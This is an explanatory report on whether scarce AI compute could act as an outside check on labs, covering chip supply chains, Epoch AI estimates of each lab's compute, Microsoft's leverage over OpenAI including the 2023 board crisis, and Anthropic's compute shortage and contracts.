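# Scarce Compute as a Limit on AI Labs, and How It Decides Who Can Offer Model Services

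## What AI services need from the physical world, and when a shortage becomes a check

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. This processing capacity, together with the buildings and power that keep it running, is usually called compute. A lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of the day. It needs compute both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Compute is a lab's largest expense. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the industry's inputs, puts it at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

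Most labs rent this equipment from cloud companies, which buy chips from a few designers, which in turn depend on a few manufacturers. A lab may therefore run short because there is not enough compute for everyone, or because someone in this chain refuses to supply it. Shortages are routine, but deliberate refusals are rarer, and whether anyone could rely on them to restrain a lab is an open question.

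### One request, traced back to the lithography machine

When somebody asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the request goes first to an application, the website or program the user sees. This is the crowded end of the chain, because a new application needs no hardware of its own, though it does need access to somebody else's. *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 AI Now Institute guide by Vipra and Myers West, described a start-up's choice as either getting computing credits or some other deal from a big technology company, or buying answers from a firm that already serves models.

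That firm is the host. Often the lab hosts its own model, but Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock also serve OpenAI's models on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI takes a share of the revenue from this traffic but has no operational control over the chips that handle it.

The host relies on a lab to make the model, and few labs work at the frontier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counted only tens of such organisations. The five with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

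The chips mostly belong to hyperscalers, very large owners of data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Smaller rental companies, or neoclouds, own part of the rest. CoreWeave, the best known of these, needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into rentable capacity in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to its disclosures.

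OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and take around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A well-known exception to such timelines is the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, which SpaceXAI reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Data centres get electricity from the grid, from new plants beside the site, or from both, as at Abilene, which starts on gas turbines and connects to the grid later. By late 2027 American AI data centres may need 20 to 30 gigawatts. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American power generation, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's, so few countries can host the industry at full scale.

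Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Nvidia's products made up roughly half of all units sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity. Most of these companies own no factories, so when their orders grow, they have to wait for other firms to expand production.

Part of that wait is for memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly type made mostly by three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They ship it to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, rather than processors, held back AI chip production in 2025. That December, a Micron executive said he had not seen a wider gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the business.

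TSMC also makes the processors. Its plants, most of them in Taiwan, produce nearly every AI chip that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design, and it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC. TSMC itself depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so no new competitor to ASML will emerge in time to help a lab that needs chips next year.

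Sastry and colleagues call this supply chain inelastic because the barriers to entry are high and output is hard to raise quickly. That is right about the number of firms but somewhat misleading about volume. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, partly because factories make more chips and partly because each generation is more powerful. Demand has still grown faster than supply, and the slowest supplier in the chain limits how quickly the others can expand.

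### Who uses the chips, and who owns them

To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of a recent Google chip, the TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

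Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) contains the newest figures for the labs, covering research, training and inference.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
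| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide because labs seldom publish this information. OpenAI, the best documented, disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure. If OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities and not only of the computing equipment, the true number would be up to about 30% smaller than the estimate. The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. It includes an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and Amazon's campus in Indiana, which held around 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic's use. With what Anthropic rented elsewhere, a total of a million or more H100-equivalents is plausible. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the hard part is estimating how much of the parent company's computing goes to the AI lab, since the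 same chips also rank advertisements, recommend videos and, at Google, serve outside customers.

Epoch AI concluded in May that the five labs together "probably" used less than half of the world's compute. The September medians for the labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of those were installed. Allowing three months for installation leaves 16 million in operation, which puts the labs' share at 38%. Allowing six months leaves 12 million and raises the share to 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds comfortably with the shorter delay, but is about as likely to be wrong as right with the longer one.

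The table probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft, Amazon and Google serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Including them might raise each lab's total by about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats whether to count them as ambiguous. The choice matters a good deal for the question of who could stop whom, because the cloud companies can already shut off the models running on those chips.

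The figures are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. The gap between the two companies has probably narrowed since, and Epoch AI expects both to take a larger share of the world total.

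OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google with around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in chips Google designed. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, although Meta had also begun to sign large deals to rent compute from others. SpaceXAI built its own data centres and now rents out some of their capacity.

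A cloud company could cut off Anthropic's or OpenAI's access to computing power, but not Google DeepMind's, because DeepMind uses its parent company's data centres. Google still relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips, as nearly everyone else does, and its data centres still need permits and electricity.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Governments noticed this dependence some time ago, and the fullest account of how they might use it is still a paper by Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper contrasts compute with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and no authority can recall the copies. Compute is a physical good, and the paper argues that it is governable because it is detectable, excludable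 and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because large AI data centres are conspicuous. The paper, published in February 2024, described supercomputers drawing up to dozens of megawatts; the developer at Abilene is aiming for 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds such sites by buying satellite pictures and looking for outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. It then searches local permit records for details. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's operating AI compute as of December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI has no power to inspect sites, so a government could presumably do better. Some buildings still escape detection. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but shows no obvious fans from above. Satellite pictures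 also cannot show who is using the machines or for what, and the rental arrangements are often secret.

Excludability means that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable or cutting the power. Any power to withhold chips depends on this. A chip also cannot serve two users at the same moment, unlike an algorithm, which a thousand people can read at once.

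An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, but can do little of the kind for talent. A count in H100-equivalents is still less exact than it looks, because it measures only peak arithmetic, and a chip's usefulness for serving a model also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI built an index that takes these factors into account and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only operations would have missed much of that growth.

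The feature with the most evidence is the concentration of the supply chain. One company makes the lithography machines, one factory dominates chip production, and three companies make the memory. With so few firms involved, a rule has to be enforced in only a few places.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these features could give a government, or another authority, three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, and where. Allocation is influencing which projects get compute, and so which systems exist and how soon. Enforcement is being able to respond when a developer breaks a rule. The three overlap, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, since refusing chips to a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement. Several proposals build on this scheme, including one to have cloud providers report on their customers.

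The authors disagree about which of these uses would be desirable, and they warn that control over compute could concentrate power or intrude on privacy. They also concede that such control is much more effective at limiting the training of models than their use. Serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips, but running a single copy may take only a few dozen. If a trained model leaks or its maker publishes it, control over large data centres does little to stop people from running it in small ones.

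### When a shortage becomes a check

Scarce compute limits what every lab can do, but it isn't a form of oversight, because nobody chose it for that purpose. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the hyperscalers' capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion for the year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. The memory shortage is a clearer example because it also raised costs for companies that had never trained a model, such as console makers. The firms that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand drove up prices in all of those industries in 2025. Shortages also affect companies that own compute. Microsoft listed the availability of AI chips as a risk in its 2023 annual report and was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware.

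A compute shortage is a constraint on AI labs. It limits careful and reckless labs alike, whether or not anybody intends it to. An outside check, by contrast, is the ability of somebody outside a lab to stop or change its conduct by withholding something it needs. A lab's dependence on compute works as a check only if five conditions hold.

1. Somebody can withhold the input. This takes the physical means and also the freedom to use them. A cloud company can switch off a tenant's servers at any time, but a contract or a court may forbid it.
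2. The lab cannot replace the input in time. For a lab with paying customers, "in time" may mean days. For one planning its next data centre it may mean a couple of years.
3. The holder can bear the cost of withholding. Otherwise the threat is empty, and the lab will know it.
4. The holder has a reason connected with the lab's conduct, as opposed to its own profit or its own lack of stock.
5. The holder is itself answerable to someone, such as a court, a regulator, an electorate or at least its shareholders.

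Scarcity affects the second and third of these at once. When every data centre is full, a lab that loses its supplier has no obvious alternative, and the supplier can rent the freed capacity to the next customer waiting. In a glut, the lab can move to another supplier, while its old one is left with expensive hardware that is losing value (the median leading chip was used to train frontier models for only 3.9 years after its release). A shortage therefore makes a check easier to apply, though it is not a check by itself.

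How hard replacement is depends on how easily labs can get compute they do not yet use. Others held at least half of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but much of it is committed under long-term contracts, so a lab that needed it quickly would have to buy out the present users.

Most of what suppliers do with their power doesn't count as a check, because a check requires a reason. Vipra and Myers West argue that scarcity gives market power to the few companies that control chips and clouds, and that these companies protect their position by tying customers to their own services and racing to release products before the products are ready. If that is right, dependence on a cloud company can push a lab to go faster. A supplier who withholds compute to win better terms has power over the lab but does not check how safely it behaves.

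Accountability is the condition people are most likely to forget, because the threat works without it. A supplier that answers to nobody could stop a lab as effectively as one supervised by a court, but the lab's conduct would then depend on the judgement of a second private company with no better claim to decide than the lab itself.

The layers of the supply chain meet these conditions to different degrees, and the firms that are hardest to replace are also the least able to target a single lab. ASML has no substitute, but it sells to chip factories, not labs. If it stopped shipping, the whole industry would slow over several years, but every installed chip would keep running. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a particular lab, but the lab could rent chips that someone else bought. A cloud company can cut off a single tenant the same day, but the tenant may already have contracts with several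 competitors. Governments can give orders to firms at several layers at once, provided that the firms or the machines are within their reach. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

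## Microsoft and OpenAI: from sole supplier to one of several

From 2019 until early 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of cloud compute, its largest investor and the holder of a licence to its technology. Microsoft should therefore have been able to dictate to OpenAI, if any supplier could dictate to a lab.

### How OpenAI came to depend on one cloud

In its early years OpenAI changed suppliers easily, according to documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that the technology news site GeekWire reviewed. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When the contract came up for renewal, Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief executive, disliked Amazon's new terms and negotiated $50 million of donated compute from Microsoft instead. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers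 to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

That freedom ended in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider, and explained that AI research needed a lot of capital for computing power. Microsoft (2019) said that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, its Azure bills would earn Microsoft far more than the investment.

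The 2019 deal also let Microsoft block major decisions at OpenAI, such as a change in its structure. Those decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, when Microsoft (2023) again described itself as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The investment came with pressure to earn revenue. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 Altman told her the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. After ChatGPT's release, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when to start charging for it, and Nadella said sooner was best.

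Vipra and Myers West argue that dependence on a cloud company pushes labs to release products faster, and this episode fits their argument fairly well. But the pressure Murati described came from the investment, not the supply of servers. Altman also had his own reason to hurry, since ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

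### November 2023: what Microsoft held and what it used

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. The board was OpenAI's internal check, and Microsoft had no seat on it. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. On Sunday night, after the board had named a new interim chief executive, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president, would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a research team. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned,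 according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would leave.

*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator, is the main source on Microsoft's contracts at the time. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, so the board had no second supplier to turn to. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions. Nadella said on the day of the dismissal that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need". If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft could probably have kept its own AI products running, and perhaps let the departing staff continue from their earlier work. Microsoft also had cash and was the investor OpenAI relied on most.

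No public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to cut off compute. Nadella promised to continue the partnership in his statements of both 17 and 19 November. The CMA read internal documents from both companies and found that Microsoft had minimal direct contact with the board. Its published decision mentions no threat to cut off compute, although it has many redactions.

Microsoft made it cheap for OpenAI's staff to leave. Many held unvested shares in OpenAI that they stood to lose if they resigned. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of taking in the team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI by then. In their letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces at length, the staff said Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone.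 Compute also mattered, since researchers need it to train large models, and Nadella had promised the new team the resources to succeed. Few other employers could have offered both jobs and chips to more than 700 people at a few days' notice.

### Who defeated the board

One reading is that Microsoft's influence as a supplier overrode OpenAI's internal check. On the Sunday morning, before the staff's letter existed, Kahn (2023) argued in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Microsoft had the decisive leverage and that Altman would probably have Nadella to thank if he returned. The CMA later concluded that without Microsoft's active support Altman might not have got his job back.

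Microsoft also had a say in who would replace the directors. On the Tuesday, Altman and its executives texted about possible candidates. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Neither joined the board, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected because of their ties to competitors.

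The other reading is that the staff decided the matter. The order of events supports this, because the revolt began before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. Several researchers resigned on the Friday night, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to go to Microsoft's competitors, and Courthouse News reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or xAI or founding a new company. If those fears were realistic, the staff had other places to go, and Microsoft's offer was partly defensive. Microsoft also had limited influence over the new board. Its president, Brad Smith, called the economist Larry Summers too risky a choice, but Summers became a director anyway. Nadella testified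 that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

On balance, the second reading explains more. A board has little left to control if almost all of a lab's researchers leave, whoever owns the servers. But the staff's threat to resign would have been easier to dismiss if leaving had meant losing a fortune, and Microsoft removed most of that financial loss. The CMA reached a similar view, calling Microsoft an influential actor in these events but not the driver of them. GeekWire's documents may make Microsoft look more powerful than it was, because Musk's side chose them as exhibits to support its case.

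Altman gained the most. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman had proposed two of the new board's three members, Summers and Bret Taylor, who then oversaw the review of the affair, as OpenAI (2023) reported. The directors who dismissed Altman had hurt their own cause by explaining so little of their reasoning. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the board's public statement.

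Microsoft acted to protect its investment and its access to talent, so this was not an outside check in the sense used here. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

Microsoft was also probably too dependent on OpenAI to cut it off. GeekWire reports from the trial that Nadella described Microsoft as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it had accepted that its own AI teams would go without scarce computing power. Shutting down OpenAI's servers would have damaged products that Microsoft was selling to its own customers.

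### What the competition authorities found

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. British merger law distinguishes the ability to materially influence a company's policy from the ability to determine it, which amounts to control. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that this influence was considerable but did not amount to control.

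The CMA's findings on compute are the best public evidence of how a sole supplier uses its position in ordinary times. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's compute to exert "significant pressure". It also found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, though it redacted the details.

In early 2023 OpenAI also approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's standard API instead. But OpenAI did reach an agreement with Apple and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers. All these disputes were over which products each company could sell and to which customers.

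OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By September 2024, it described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of their use. OpenAI wanted looser terms by then, so it had a reason to stress its dependence, but the CMA's own reading of the companies' documents supported OpenAI's later account.

The CMA then closed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Too much time had passed for it to act on the influence Microsoft acquired in 2019, and it found that Microsoft had not since gained control of OpenAI, partly because the companies had loosened their compute contract two months earlier. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who accused big technology companies of persuading the prime minister to defang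 the regulator. The CMA stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the same kind of deal more broadly in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the report, the cloud companies obtained large equity stakes, some rights to a share of revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs committed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services.

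MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) lists the competition problems that might follow. Other companies could find it harder to get computing resources and engineers, the labs could find it more expensive to switch suppliers, and the cloud companies could see sensitive information that their rivals could not. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of the report.

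### How the contract loosened

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their terms three times since the start of 2025.

| Terms from | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where its products could run |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI could also build more, mainly for research and training | API on Azure only |
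| October 2025 | Any supplier | API on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, with new products normally launching first on Azure |

Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy from others only what Microsoft did not supply. In the January announcement, Microsoft (2025) also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres in the United States.

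Microsoft had its own reasons to give up exclusivity. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year, far more than Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet. Exclusivity is valuable to a supplier only while it can meet the customer's demand. If Microsoft insisted on it beyond that point, it would hold back the growth of OpenAI, which it partly owns.

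Microsoft's old approval rights gave it leverage in the October agreement. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to convert its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. An investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. According to Microsoft (2025), it received in return for its consent a stake of roughly 27% (worth about $135 billion), a licence that runs until 2032, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal.

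The same agreement weakened OpenAI's power to cut Microsoft off from future models. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could have done so by declaring that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level system it was founded to build. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's licence now also covers models developed after one.

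Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute one of OpenAI's products for businesses, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Azure, and index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* describes the conflict between OpenAI's contracts with Amazon and Microsoft as a legal danger for OpenAI. In April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership was limiting the company's reach among business customers.

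Microsoft settled the conflict on 27 April 2026 by agreeing that OpenAI could sell every product on any cloud. Microsoft (2026) also announced that its own licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap that The Information, a technology news site, reported as $38 billion.

With the power it had as a supplier in 2023, Microsoft would have had little reason to accept these terms. But by 2026 it owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and stood to profit from OpenAI's sales through Amazon.

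### What OpenAI has signed and what is running

OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud six days after the October agreement closed, and expanded it in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had a contract with Google's cloud. CoreWeave put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at up to $22.4 billion in September 2025. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data centres for Stargate.

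OpenAI is also trying to depend less on Nvidia. It plans to deploy six gigawatts of chips from AMD. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom, a chip company that helps others turn their designs into products, announced plans for ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design itself. They planned to begin installing the chips in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029, so at best only the first of them could be in use by late 2026. OpenAI would still depend on the same few manufacturers of processors and memory as its competitors.

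The Oracle, AMD and Broadcom plans are each much larger than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. Adding them together could count some capacity twice, because the chips from one agreement may go into the buildings from another. OpenAI's commitments of $1.4 trillion were nearly 70 times its 2025 revenue, so it can pay for all of them only if it grows very quickly or keeps finding investors.

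OpenAI depends less on any single cloud provider than it does on Nvidia. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that it had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and that having several gave it "resilience". Azure will probably still carry most of OpenAI's cloud work for some years, so a sudden break with Microsoft would hurt badly, particularly while other data centres are full. But OpenAI could keep some services running elsewhere, which it could not have done in 2023. Cutting off its cloud computing entirely would now require Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave to act together, and any one of them could gain business by refusing.

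## Anthropic: a lab short of compute rents from its competitors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others. It already has the choice of suppliers that OpenAI spent years negotiating for, but all four of these companies also develop models that compete with Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic needed far more compute than it had ordered.

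### How the shortage reached customers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year but saw an annualised rate of 80-fold in early 2026. An annualised rate is the growth a company would see over a year if one quarter's pace continued. Tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth, so Anthropic's business roughly tripled in three months.

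No lab can buy that much compute at short notice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which means much of the compute it used in early 2026 was probably ordered in late 2024 and early 2025. Its revenue for the whole of 2024 was $386 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it was $11.6 billion. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

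Anthropic rationed its compute, partly by price. It also tightened session limits, which cap how much a subscriber can use Claude within a few hours, and restricted free use and third-party tools. The session limits especially annoyed heavy users, and HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that some of them moved their work to Codex, OpenAI's competing programming tool. In May, after renting a data centre from SpaceX, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, on its main paid plans. It also stopped lowering limits at peak hours and let developers send many more requests to its Opus models. The speed of the reversal suggests that a lack of machines caused the limits.

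The shortage customers faced also depended on how Anthropic divided its compute. The prospectus gives the total and the part used to serve paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
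| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

While customers were hitting their limits, the share of compute spending used to serve them fell from 44% to at most 27%, and the share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. Anthropic could have relaxed the limits sooner by training less. Cutting free access would have helped much less, because it took up at most 7% of compute spending. Anthropic evidently didn't think it could spare compute from research. According to the newsletter thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

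The shortage also coincided with much better margins. Revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that came from more efficient models, but a company short of compute can also sell nearly all the capacity it sets aside for customers. The trend reversed in the third quarter, when compute spending rose from $5.6 billion to the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI reports, revenue grew only about 45%, and Anthropic made a small operating loss. Thezvi blames the slower growth mainly on Anthropic's models, which had fallen behind some competitors' for a time. That would mean compute was no longer the only limit on Anthropic's growth.

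### $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic responded to the shortage by signing large compute contracts, but estimates of their total value vary widely. A confidential draft of its prospectus seen by Reuters in late September gave at least $518 billion over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The first public version, on 26 October, left the total blank, and journalists calculated their own. Fortune added capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 to the contracts already signed and got $542 billion to $567 billion. MarketWatch got up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that this figure combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

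An updated prospectus then put the total at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. The 10 November amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure. The figures for individual suppliers come from the September draft and the October filing, so they do not add up to the November total.

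| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion (September) | Mainly five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion (October) | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion (September), up to $114.5 billion (October) | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion (October) | May 2026 to April 2036 | Must pay any shortfall |
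| Microsoft | $31.4 billion (September) | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |

Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds whose contracts have had problems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together account for about $255 billion, a little over a quarter of the November total. But Anthropic depends on Google more than Google's share suggests, because the AI chips it leases from Broadcom are TPUs, which Google designed.

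The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe Google about $31 billion. According to the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

A take-or-pay contract binds the buyer, but it protects the buyer only if the supplier's right to leave is also limited. Anthropic seems fairly well protected in this respect. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless there is a default. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are also mostly non-cancelable except after a serious, uncorrected breach, according to a Data Center Dynamics report cited in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A cloud company that cut Anthropic off would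 therefore risk a lawsuit and the loss of years of guaranteed income. It is less clear what the company would owe if it delivered late or delivered less than Anthropic hoped.

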